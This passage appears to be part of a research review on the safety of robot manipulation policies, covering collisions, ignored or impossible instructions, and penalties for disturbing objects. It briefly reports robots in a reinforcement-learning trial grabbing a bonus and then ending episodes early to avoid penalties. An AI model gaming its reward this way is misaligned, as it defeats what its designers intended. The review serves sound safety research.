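The three sets of 8,000 demonstrations cover the same tasks and differ only in how many of their scenes contain obstacles, so comparing them is the best test of coverage. Replacing clean demonstrations with cluttered ones more than doubled both the success rate and the hard success rate in clutter. At 20 rollouts per task, each rate comes from about 240 rollouts. The 22.5-point gain in hard success therefore has a margin of error of about 8 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

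Yet the share of successes that were unsafe barely changed. Both the clean-only policy and the policy trained entirely in clutter disturbed an object or pressed on furniture in about a third of their successes in cluttered scenes. Because the second policy succeeded more often, unsafe successes rose from 8% to 17% of all rollouts. This matches the prediction that some rollouts that used to fail would succeed with a collision.

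Cluttered demonstrations may still have taught avoidance. Li and colleagues don't give a collision rate for each training set, and the unsafe share of successes leaves out failed rollouts, such as one in which the clean-only policy knocks over a bottle and then drops its target. The clean-only policy's few successes may also have come from easy layouts, where a nearly straight path missed most of the obstacles. If the cluttered-only policy succeeded in harder layouts with the same unsafe share, it must have become better at avoiding obstacles. The clean-only policy also had only about 57 successes in clutter, so a difference of ten percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

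The results are also too imprecise to choose between training only on clutter and training on a mixture. Li and colleagues suggest that the cluttered-only policy did best in clutter because it never had to reconcile detours with the direct movements in clean demonstrations. But its hard success rate was only 2.3 points higher than that of the policy trained on an equally large mixed set, a difference well within the margin of error. In clean scenes, the mixed policy's success rate was 11 points higher. A mixture therefore looks like the better choice for a robot that works in both tidy and crowded rooms.

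Adding obstacles to the demonstrations also changes the camera images, so part of the gain may come from the policy finding the target more reliably rather than avoiding obstacles. Training on demonstrations with the same bottles at the side of the table would help separate the two effects.

### Collision-free demonstrations in LIBERO-Safety

Cui and colleagues provide the missing collision rates for policies trained without obstacles, but their comparison is less controlled. Their full training set contains 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for 40 tasks. To make them, a person marks only a few key positions of the gripper relative to the target object, such as just before the grasp, at the grasp and at release. Software then creates five variants of each position and picks one at random for each stage, so a task with four stages has 625 possible combinations.

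The software then moves the objects to a new layout, and a motion planner finds a path through the chosen positions that keeps the robot and anything it holds clear of every obstacle. People spend about 1.8 minutes per task on this process, compared with 7.4 minutes when they steer the robot by hand. Cui and colleagues generated 500 candidate demonstrations for each task, and people rejected those that didn't complete the task or broke a safety constraint. The scenes also vary in lighting, textures, camera angle and the robot's starting pose.

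As a comparison, the researchers took π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT and tested them in obstacle scenes without any fine-tuning, and again after fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles:

| Policy | Fine-tuning | Safe success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 0.7% | 75.7% |
| π0.5 | Obstacle-free demonstrations | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 0.0% | 80.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Obstacle-free demonstrations | 10.7% | 64.0% |

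Learning the tasks without obstacles reduced collisions by about 16 points, possibly because the arm wandered less. Collision rates remained far higher than those of policies trained on the full LIBERO-Safety data. In scenes where simulated hands hold unfamiliar objects, π0.5 trained on the full data collided in 10.0% of rollouts, and OpenVLA-OFT in 11.7%.

The difference of about 50 points is large, but coverage may not account for all of it. Cui and colleagues describe the comparison set only as demonstrations without safety-critical obstacles, so it may also differ from the full set in size, tasks or variety. The obstacle scenes may also have differed between the two groups of policies. RoboPRO controls these factors better but does not report the collision rates. Together, the two studies are good evidence that policies need obstacles in their training demonstrations, but they do not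 show how much this reduces the collision rate.

When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles, π0.5 took a direct path, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised detours. They show this in a picture but don't report how often it happened. They credit the variety of the training data, but they don't repeat the test with a policy trained on less varied demonstrations, so the cause remains a guess.

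RoboPRO's success rates suggest the same thing. The policy trained only in cluttered scenes succeeded in 66.7% of clean rollouts, 4.5 percentage points less than the policy trained only in clean scenes, so its skill evidently didn't depend on obstacles being present. The success rate doesn't show whether the policy took a direct path, because a needless detour through an empty workspace would also reach the target.

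### More demonstrations of the same tasks

Recording more demonstrations should reduce accidental slips, but it does little about the demonstrators' habits. Two of the studies compare smaller and larger training sets in enough detail to estimate the effect. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the reduction, assuming independent rollouts. A negative value means the problem got worse.

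| Policy and benchmark | Demonstrations per task | Measure | Smaller set | Larger set | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Safety | 50 and 500 | Rollouts with a collision | 12.7% | 10.0% | −5 to 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Safety | 50 and 500 | Rollouts with a collision | 20.0% | 11.7% | 0 to 17 |
| π0.5, RoboPRO | 100 and 200 | Unsafe share of cluttered successes | 28% | 34% | −18 to 6 |

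Cui and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations improve both success and safety, but their evidence for π0.5 is weak. Their protocol has five tasks, ten trials per task and three training runs, for a total of 150 rollouts. The collision rates therefore correspond to 19 collisions after training on the smaller set and 15 after training on the larger one, a difference that could easily be chance. The success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%, but its standard deviation across training runs was 6.1 points with the larger set.

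The number of rollouts is uncertain, because no whole number of successes out of 150 gives 48.9% (73 would be 48.7% and 74 would be 49.3%). The reported 11.7% collision rate for OpenVLA-OFT doesn't fit 150 rollouts either. The intervals in the table may also be too narrow, because repeated trials of the same five tasks aren't fully independent. The hazards in the π0.5 test were simulated hands holding objects, so the result is only indirect evidence about objects left on a table.

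The result for OpenVLA-OFT is stronger but barely distinguishable from no effect. The two tests together suggest that using ten times as many demonstrations modestly reduces collisions. Even with 500 demonstrations per task, π0.5's success rate remained far below the motion planner's 87% in the same scenes.

It is also unclear whether the larger number of demonstrations caused the improvement. Each LIBERO-Safety demonstration can have a new object layout and starting pose, so the larger set probably also covers more layouts and poses. Cui and colleagues attribute the gain to broader coverage of robot states. They could separate the effects of quantity and coverage by comparing 500 demonstrations in 50 layouts with 500 demonstrations in 500 layouts.

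RoboPRO has a similar problem because its obstacles also vary between demonstrations, but the proportion of cluttered scenes stays fixed. Doubling the number of demonstrations changed the success rate by about one point and didn't measurably improve hard success. Li and colleagues take this to mean that π0.5 had already learned most of what it could from 8,000 demonstrations of this kind. If so, the remaining unsafe successes probably don't come from having too few demonstrations.

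### When extra demonstrations don't help

Peng and colleagues tested smaller numbers of demonstrations, training π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 or 40 per task in the Clutter and Cabinet families while keeping the tasks the same. The results differed greatly between the two families.

In Clutter, π0.5 got better at completing the tasks with more demonstrations. It never broke a safety rule, even without fine-tuning, so more demonstrations could not reduce violations. The lack of violations depends on the rule, which forbids toppling and dropping. A robot that slid a cup several centimetres without tipping it would pass, whereas RoboPRO would record a disturbance.

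In Cabinet, fine-tuning made the policy act more often and lowered the violation rate in the rollouts where it acted. But the share of safe successes stayed near zero and didn't rise steadily with more demonstrations. Safe success requires the robot to finish the task, so a policy that almost never finishes will score near zero however carefully it moves. For such tasks, the violation rate in rollouts where the policy acts is a better measure of how extra data affects safety.

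The test changes the amount of training as well as the number of demonstrations, because every model trained for two passes over its own data. The model with 40 demonstrations per task therefore received about five times as much training as the one with 8. This should have favoured the larger sets, which makes the lack of progress in Cabinet more striking. Some of the improvement in Clutter may also have come from the longer training.

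The demonstrations in Peng and colleagues' benchmark were probably more alike than those in LIBERO-Safety. Each base task has a fixed set of objects, layout and starting pose for the robot. The demonstrations vary in the grasp, the approach, the lift height and how the planner begins its search. Forty such recordings show a policy many ways to move through one arrangement, but give few examples of how to adapt when a cup is somewhere else. That could explain why extra demonstrations seemed to reduce collisions a little in LIBERO-Safety but did little for safe success in Cabinet, though the tasks and scores also differ.

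Peng and colleagues suspect that Cabinet needs different kinds of demonstrations, such as near-failures, recoveries and alternative safe approaches. This fits the concern about drift in behaviour cloning, but their released demonstrations are all safe successes, so they didn't test the idea. Cui and colleagues also note that their data focuses on safe demonstrations and leaves out unsafe near-misses. A simple experiment would replace some of the ordinary demonstrations with recoveries and keep the total the same.

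### Familiar tasks in changed scenes

Peng and colleagues tested how far the learned behaviour extends by giving the fine-tuned policies four variations of each task. In each variation they made only one change, which was to recolour the target object, reword the instruction, move the task objects or place the same tabletop in another room. The goal and the safety rules stayed the same.

Safe success for π0.5 fell most when the target had a new colour or the table stood in a different room. π0 was more sensitive to moved objects and new surroundings, while SmolVLA lost nearly all its safe successes when the instruction changed. Peng and colleagues suggest that the policies learned behaviour tied to particular scenes instead of a general response to the safety rule. This fits the idea that a policy trained on a narrow range of demonstrations can rely on their accidental features.

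Safe success can drop without a rise in disturbance. For example, a policy that no longer recognises a recoloured mug may do nothing, failing the task without touching anything. The four variations help show what a policy depends on, but they don't all test avoidance. Moving objects can require the arm to take a different path around a bottle, while changing the wall colour shouldn't.

Peng and colleagues also ran π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 on a physical Franka arm. They used Clutter tasks and the first half of the Cabinet tasks, which ends when the drawer is open and its path is clear. For each of 12 combinations of policy, task family and condition, they ran 30 rollouts on the physical arm and 30 in similar simulated scenes. A human operator judged safety on the physical arm because the automatic checks rely on exact information from the simulator.

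In all four settings, the three policies ranked in the same order by safe success in simulation as in the physical trials. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Some disagreement was likely because the scenes matched only approximately and the two sets of judgements used different methods. Still, a training set that halves violations in simulation may not halve them on a real table.

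The simulator did reproduce at least one kind of mistake. In both settings, GR00T N1.6 sometimes knocked over an object in front of the drawer and then opened the drawer successfully.

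## Experiments that change the instruction

In the collisions described so far, the robot mostly hit an object on its way to something else. A robot can also pick up, carry or switch on an object that isn't in the instruction, because its policy is carrying out the wrong task. Researchers study this problem by keeping the scene the same and changing only the instruction.

### When the scene predicts the task

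Suppose a table holds a mug and a bowl, and all 50 demonstrations recorded there come with the instruction "pick up the mug". The image of the table is then enough to predict what the demonstrators did. A policy that ignores the instruction gets as low a behaviour cloning loss as one that follows it, and the two behave differently only when someone asks for the bowl. This is a form of causal confusion in which the scene is the misleading cue.

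Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the effect with Bayes' rule. For an observation *o*, an instruction *l* and an action *a*:

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\, P(l \mid a, o)$$

The first factor is how likely the action is given the image alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose the image alone makes reaching for the mug 98% likely and reaching for the bowl 2% likely. If the words "pick up the bowl" fit the bowl ten times as well as the mug, the robot reaches for the bowl only 17% of the time. The words would have to fit the bowl 49 times as well to make the two actions equally likely.

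To see how far the image alone determines the task, Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from the standard LIBERO tasks:

| Policy | Average success with instructions | Spatial, without | Object, without | Goal, without | Long tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

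All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so the image can't reveal which task to do. A policy that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded at almost exactly that rate. In the other suites the scene reveals the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction. A high success rate on those suites is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

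### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test this directly. Its 50 tasks combine LIBERO's scene layouts with new but feasible instructions. Some instructions name an object that was only part of the background during training, and others name an object that the fine-tuning data didn't contain. Each policy attempted every task 50 times. The table shows how often the gripper touched the object named in the new instruction, how often it touched the object from the scene's original task, and how often the robot completed each task.

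| Policy | Touched named object | Touched familiar object | Completed new task | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the familiar task far more often than the one in the instruction. In the tasks based on LIBERO-Spatial, π0 still touched the object named in the instruction in 70.9% of rollouts, and it touched the familiar object in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so it touched both objects in at least 8% of rollouts.

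Fang and colleagues also plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials of pick-and-place tasks. With the original instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the familiar and the named object. With an empty instruction, they still centred mainly on the familiar object.

Removing the familiar object from the scene raised contact with the named object from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%, averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. The instructions were identical, so the familiar object had evidently been drawing the robot away. But removing any object also makes a scene less crowded, and removing a different object instead would show how much of the gain came from that.

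The same thing happened on a physical arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of moving a cup and pouring coke into it, plus one demonstration each for two other drinks. When told to pour one of the other drinks, the robot often poured the coke, which can't be undone. In another scene, the policy had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, the robot often then moved the banana too.

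### Ignoring the instruction or misidentifying the object

When a robot takes the wrong object, its policy may be ignoring the instruction, or it may be responding to the words but misidentifying the object they refer to. Which object the robot takes can help distinguish the two. A policy that ignores the instruction should return to the familiar object, whereas one that misidentifies the target could pick any object that resembles the description.

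Fang and colleagues recorded which object the physical robot tried to pick up in each trial. The table covers four scenes, each with two less familiar instructions and ten trials per instruction:

| Scene | Named object | Familiar object | Another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three drinks cans | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Tape, mustard and crisps | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Identical cups in the middle, left and right | 5 | 15 | 0 |
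| Identical corn cans on a table, plate and bowl | 13 | 0 | 7 |

The robot took the familiar object in 19 of the 29 wrong picks, but 15 of those 19 involved the cups. With the corn cans, it never picked the familiar can on the table by mistake. Instead, it took the can in the bowl when asked for the one on the plate, or the reverse, which looks like misidentification. Even the cup errors don't prove that the policy ignored the instruction, because a policy that can't interpret "left" might also default to the familiar cup.

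In simulation, the touch rates put a rough upper limit on how much of the robot's behavior the familiar object can explain. In the LIBERO-CF tasks that name a different object in a LIBERO-Object scene, OpenVLA-OFT touched the familiar object in 99.6% of rollouts. π0 touched it in 59.4% and the named object in 6.0%, so it touched neither in at least a third of its rollouts. In some of those it may have mistaken another object for the named one, and in others it may have touched nothing.

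The wrong-object grasps in LIBERO-Safety probably belong with the misidentifications. Cui and colleagues list "semantic misalignment" and poorly chosen paths among the main limits on task success. Most of their physical tests gave the policies instructions for tasks like those in the training data. If each scene had only one usual task, a policy that ignored the words and did that task would still have reached for the right object. Because the layouts vary, however, a policy that had memorised where the target usually stands could have reached for the wrong one. Repeating the failed trials with an empty instruction would help distinguish the two explanations. If the robot still took the same wrong object, the words probably weren't the reason.

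### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no change to the trained policy. It computes one action from the image and instruction and another from the image alone, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{image+words}} - a_{\text{image}})$$

Suppose a policy moves the gripper 10 mm towards the mug when given only the image, and 2 mm towards it when also given the instruction. Setting ω to 1.5, the value used for π0.5, increases this 8 mm reduction to 12 mm, so the gripper moves 2 mm away from the mug.

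The image-only action can come from the same policy with the instruction left out or from a second network trained without instructions. The second network worked better for π0.5. Contact with the named object rose from 30.8% to 46.3%. Completion of the familiar task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, but contact with the familiar object fell only from 65.6% to 52.2%. The robot often still touched the familiar object and then failed to finish the familiar task, so completion rates overstate how well the remedy protects that object.

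The second network raised memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 GB and the time to compute a chunk of actions from 80 to about 133 milliseconds. Setting ω too high also made the movements less accurate.

Adding demonstrations is another way to break the link between scene and task. On the physical arm, Fang and colleagues added up to two demonstrations of each alternative task to the 20 demonstrations of the familiar one. For putting a cup on a plate or in a basket, successes rose from 3 of 20 trials with no added demonstrations to 16 of 20 with two. For picking up the left or right cup, they rose only from 0 to 6 of 20. The second task is the better test, because the robot could already pick up a cup and only had to pick up a different one.

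### Empty, meaningless and impossible instructions

The instructions in LIBERO-CF specify a different task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the instruction gives the robot nothing it can do. A deployed robot could face this if speech recognition drops a sentence, picks up a nearby conversation or passes on a request for an object that isn't there.

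The experiment took 20 starting states from each of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and ran every instruction from all 200 states, using the same random seeds for each instruction. After each step, the software checked the goals of all ten tasks, not just the intended one. A robot counted as holding still only if it touched nothing, completed no task and kept its gripper within 5 cm of its starting position.

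The six policies came from five model families. Two were versions of GR00T N1.7, one released by NVIDIA and one that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves. The table shows how often each policy completed its assigned task with the original instruction, and how often it completed any of the ten tasks with the others:

| Policy | Original instruction | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
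| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (fine-tuned) | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |

When the instruction was empty, all six policies still moved the robot in every rollout. π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of 200 rollouts and on the stove in another 28. The fine-tuned GR00T most often put the wine bottle on the rack, but it turned on the stove in 45 rollouts. All six policies started from the same scenes, so the differences in their default tasks came from the policies themselves.

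Completion rates understate how often the robots touched objects. With an empty instruction, Fast-WAM completed a task in only 61 of its 200 rollouts, but it always touched a movable object first, the bowl in 186 rollouts and the cream cheese in 14. SmolVLA completed almost no tasks but touched the stove first in 198 rollouts. Jang and colleagues recorded contact and completed tasks but not displacement, so it is unknown how many objects the robots moved without completing a task.

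A standard success rate would not show most of this. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed the task assigned to the starting state in 9% of rollouts, which could suggest that the robot mostly did nothing.

Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T policies impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither policy held still in any of the 400 rollouts. NVIDIA's version completed some other task in 73.0% of rollouts, and the fine-tuned version did so in 61.0%. When the instruction named an absent object, the fine-tuned version completed a task in 63.5% of rollouts.

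Yet the same two policies followed valid instructions well. When Jang and colleagues replaced the instruction with one for another of the ten tasks, the policies completed the new task in 96.0% and 92.0% of rollouts. The training data explains the apparent contradiction with LIBERO-CF. LIBERO-Goal pairs one scene with ten instructions, so a policy must use the words to fit the demonstrations. In LIBERO-Object, the scene identifies the task. Jang and colleagues cite *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which four policies went for the original LIBERO-Object target in 86.5–98.3% of trials when the instruction named something else.

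### Why the robots don't hold still

Training with several instructions per scene can teach a policy which task to do, but not when to do nothing. Jang and colleagues point out that every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some data pipelines also delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move. The training data therefore gives the policy an action to copy for every input and contains no examples of the robot waiting because it has nothing to do.

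The opposite failure, not starting when asked, appeared only when Jang and colleagues added a safeguard. The unmodified policies started moving in all 1,200 rollouts with the original instructions.

One safeguard put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. Another was a gate that compared the policy's first chunk of actions with the chunk it would produce for an empty instruction. If the two differed by no more than the policy's usual random variation, the gate kept the robot still for the whole rollout.

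| Policy | Success, no safeguard | Success, added sentence | Success, gate | Held still with gate when given no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99–100% |
| GR00T N1.7 (fine-tuned) | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66–100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |

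The added sentence never made a robot hold still. It increased the number of unrequested tasks that three of the policies completed, and it almost stopped SmolVLA from completing requested ones. The gate worked well for five policies, wrongly holding the robot still on at most 5% of valid instructions. With π0.5, it held the robot still on 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of the rollouts with "xxx". These results cover only empty, vague and nonsense inputs. An impossible request could still change the policy's first actions enough to pass the gate.

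Another remedy, which tests the missing-examples explanation more directly, is to train the policy to hold still when it has no real task. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 again on the same 200 demonstrations, but gave each training sample a 15% chance of having its instruction replaced by an empty, neutral or random one and its action replaced by holding still. They trained three versions with different random seeds. In 1,800 rollouts with no real task, none of these versions completed any task, whereas the version trained without these examples did so in 60.5–63.0% of rollouts. The new versions touched nothing in at least 98% of rollouts for each kind of input. Their success on valid instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%, so the added examples did not measurably reduce it.

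Jang and colleagues don't consider this a reliable way to keep the robot from starting, because the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. In two of the three versions, the arm held still in as few as 1% and 25% of rollouts, respectively, for some inputs. Slow drift without contact matters less for nearby objects than for a person who expects the robot to stay still, but it could be a problem if there is a glass beside the gripper.

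The examples didn't help with requests for absent objects, which is a more serious limitation. All three versions still started every time and completed some task in 66–70% of rollouts. They had learned to hold still when the input didn't look like a task, but not when the task was impossible.

Blocking the robot whenever the instruction is empty would be simpler still, and it would work if an operator confirms every command. But it wouldn't stop the robot from acting on "xxx" or an overheard sentence. All the experiments used one simulated kitchen, so the exact rates may not carry over to other scenes.

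### Telling the robot to be careful

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, provide early evidence that adding "gently" or "don't knock anything over" to an instruction can fail to prevent accidents. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. The researchers showed GPT-4o, a vision-language model, an image of a simulated table and asked for instructions that would make objects move gently or not at all. They then gave these instructions to 3D-Diffuser, a smaller policy than most VLAs, and counted objects falling off the table as unsafe.

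The robot still made objects fall. One instruction was to rotate a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place. Another was to adjust the position of the arm's base without moving the arm. That may be impossible, so the instruction resembles the impossible requests in the tests by Jang and colleagues.

These are selected examples without a failure rate. They show that asking a robot to be careful doesn't guarantee careful behaviour, but not whether it makes accidents more or less common. Testing that would require running the same task from the same starting states with and without the word "gently".

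Unfamiliar wording can also disrupt the task itself. 3D-Diffuser trained on benchmark instructions that contained no adverbs, and it never succeeded with "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself." The phrase "towards yourself" may have caused that failure, since it could mean towards the robot or towards the person.

A policy might respond better if it had seen the safety rule during training. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned policies in three ways: without the rule, with the rule in plain language, and with the rule as a formula in temporal logic. They compared the results in two of their task families, where higher safety scores are better:

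| Task family | Policy | No rule | Plain language | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | π0.5 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 69.2 |
| Jar | GR00T N1.6 | 51.4 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| Jar | SmolVLA | 30.3 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Stack | π0.5 | 69.7 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| Stack | GR00T N1.6 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 40.5 |
| Stack | SmolVLA | 22.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |

In Jar, the plain-language rule raised all three scores by 11 to 13 points. In Stack, it lowered two of them by 7 to 8 points and raised the third by 2.5. The smaller changes could be due to chance differences in training. The Stack result is more relevant to side effects because only the Stack rule protects objects other than the target.

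The kind of rule may explain the difference. "Close the jar before lifting it" describes a movement that appears in the demonstrations, so it can work like an extra step in the instruction. "Don't topple anything" doesn't correspond to any single movement, and because all the demonstrations were safe, they don't show how behaviour differs without that sentence. The policy can therefore minimise the behaviour cloning loss without connecting the sentence with care, just as it can ignore the word "mug" if every demonstrator picks up the mug.

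A better test would train one policy on both careful and hurried demonstrations, with the word "carefully" only in the instructions for the careful ones. The word would then help predict the recorded actions, and researchers could count the objects the robot disturbs with and without "carefully" in its instructions.

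## Trials of training that penalises disturbance

A policy can learn to ignore an instruction to be careful, because behaviour cloning trains it only to match recorded actions. A more direct remedy is to change the training objective so that disturbing an object worsens the policy's score. This requires the robot to act during training while software or a person records what happens to nearby objects. Researchers used the same idea in impact measures for gridworlds, and it has since been tried on simulated robots in kitchens and whole houses.

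### A penalty on displacement

Ni and colleagues ran an early detailed trial with the ManipulaTHOR robot. Their displacement penalty lowers the robot's reward when objects move away from their starting positions and restores most of that reward when they return. With the penalty's weight, λ, set to 15, pushing a chair 30 cm and leaving it there lowers the reward by 4.5, while returning it after 20 steps reduces the loss to about 0.8. The robots made some use of this, moving an object and then returning it to roughly its original position in about 5% of test rollouts.

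The robots trained in 19 scenes and had their final test in five others, with target objects they had not handled before. The table gives averages over five training runs per method, each 45 million simulation frames long. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance | Successes with a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% | 57% |
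| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% | 42% |
| Penalty after 20 million frames without one | 80.1% | 46.5% | 42% |
| Adaptive penalty, initial weight 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% | 51% |
| Adaptive penalty, initial weight 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

Penalising the robot for disturbance from the start of training usually prevented it from learning the task. Of 20 such runs, including some with extra prediction tasks, 16 ended with a success rate below 10%. In these failed runs, the robot picked up the target in 94.1% of rollouts, which earned it a bonus, and then ended the rollout within about seven of the 200 available steps to avoid further penalties. Ni and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged the robot from exploring long enough to learn how to deliver the object.

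The solution was to let the robot learn the task first and add the penalty afterwards. Compared with training without a penalty, this raised success without disturbance by 11 percentage points and lowered overall success by less than 3 points. In 42% of its successes, the robot still left other objects out of place by a total of about 1 cm or more. Larger displacements were rarer. About 80% of all rollouts succeeded with a total displacement below 1 metre, and these made up nearly all of the successes.

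Further training without a penalty raised the success rate from 73.3% at 20 million frames to 82.7% at 45 million, but the share of successes that involved a disturbance was 57% at both points. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports a similar result for VLAs in its LIBERO audit. Two policies that had received reinforcement learning for task success were safe in 76.4% and 78.2% of rollouts, within the range of 71.8–82.0% for the 16 policies trained only by imitation.

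Ni and colleagues also trained the robot's network to predict, at each step, whether the chosen action would increase the total displacement by at least 1 mm. About 90% of actions didn't, so training used a loss function designed for rare events. This extra task sped up early learning, raising success after 20 million unpenalised frames from 73.3% to 78.3%. At the end of two-stage training, however, success without disturbance was 47.1% with the prediction task and 46.5% without it. A general-purpose task that didn't involve disturbance, inferring the robot's action from what it saw before and after, gave 46.9%. Predicting disturbance therefore seems to add little once the reward penalises it.

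Ni and colleagues noticed that their robots often hit objects partly because the robots couldn't turn the camera to see them or rotate the arm to get around them, so the researchers added both movements to the controls. Without those movements, a penalty could at best teach the robot to stay away from crowded areas.

### Limiting the average cost

In the displacement trial, the researchers had to choose how much a centimetre of displacement should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning asks them for a limit instead. If $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ the expected total cost of safety violations and *b* the limit, the problem is:

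$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le b$$

The usual solution, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into a penalty whose weight λ changes during training. Leaving out the details that keep each step small, the updates are:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda_k}\nabla\big[J_R(\theta_k) - \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)\big]$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha\,\big(J_C(\theta_k) - b\big)$$

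The first line moves the policy's parameters θ towards more reward and less cost. The second raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, though never below zero. η and α are step sizes. If the limit is 2.3 violations per rollout, the policy averages 12 and α is 0.035, one update raises λ by 0.34. Three such updates bring it to about 1, where reward and cost count equally.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a policy that had already learned by imitation to move around simulated houses and pick things up. They set each limit at 20% of the cost that the same policy reached after reinforcement learning for the task alone. The software adds 1 to the cost each time it detects one of five kinds of violation. The table gives the average cost per rollout for a policy trained on the task reward alone and one trained with the cost limit:

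| Violation | What the robot does | Task reward alone | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | Collides in a confined space | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | Hits something it saw earlier but no longer sees | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | Disturbs an object in a dense group | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | Disturbs an object in an unstable position | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | Disturbs a listed hazard, such as a handsaw | 0.020 | 0.065 |
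| Total | | 12.010 | 1.770 |

The simulator finds unstable objects by pushing each object with a force of about 0.2 N, recording which ones move, and then restoring the scene. It finds fragile collections by grouping movable objects that stand close together. A single cup standing firmly in the middle of a table is in neither category, so a robot that pushed it in full view would apparently incur no penalty.

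Violations involving fragile collections and critical points, the two categories most clearly about objects unrelated to the task, fell by a combined 83%. But they were rare to begin with and contributed only 4% of the total reduction. Corners and blind spots contributed 97%, while violations involving dangerous equipment became slightly more common. A robot can therefore achieve most of the improvement by no longer bumping into walls and door frames, without being more careful around fragile objects. Some blind-spot collisions involve movable things such as chairs, but the published figures don't separate these from collisions with other furniture and doors.

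After training, Zhang and colleagues added a more direct measure, a check that counts any object the robot causes to fall. Its average cost per rollout was 0.679 with the task reward alone and 0.185 with the cost limit, a reduction of 73%. They present this as evidence that the policy generalises to safety rules it never trained on. However, the original five checks already caught 96.7% of the falls, so the result is better evidence about irrelevant objects than about new rules.

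Across the three tasks, the reduction in cost didn't come at the expense of success. Each entry gives the success rate, followed by the average cost per rollout:

| Task | Task reward alone | Costs subtracted from reward | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

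The gains in success are small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 200 test tasks. Zhang and colleagues' main result is an 83.6% reduction in the sum of the three costs. The find-and-pick-up task accounts for most of that sum, and even the constrained policy averaged about eight violations per rollout on it.

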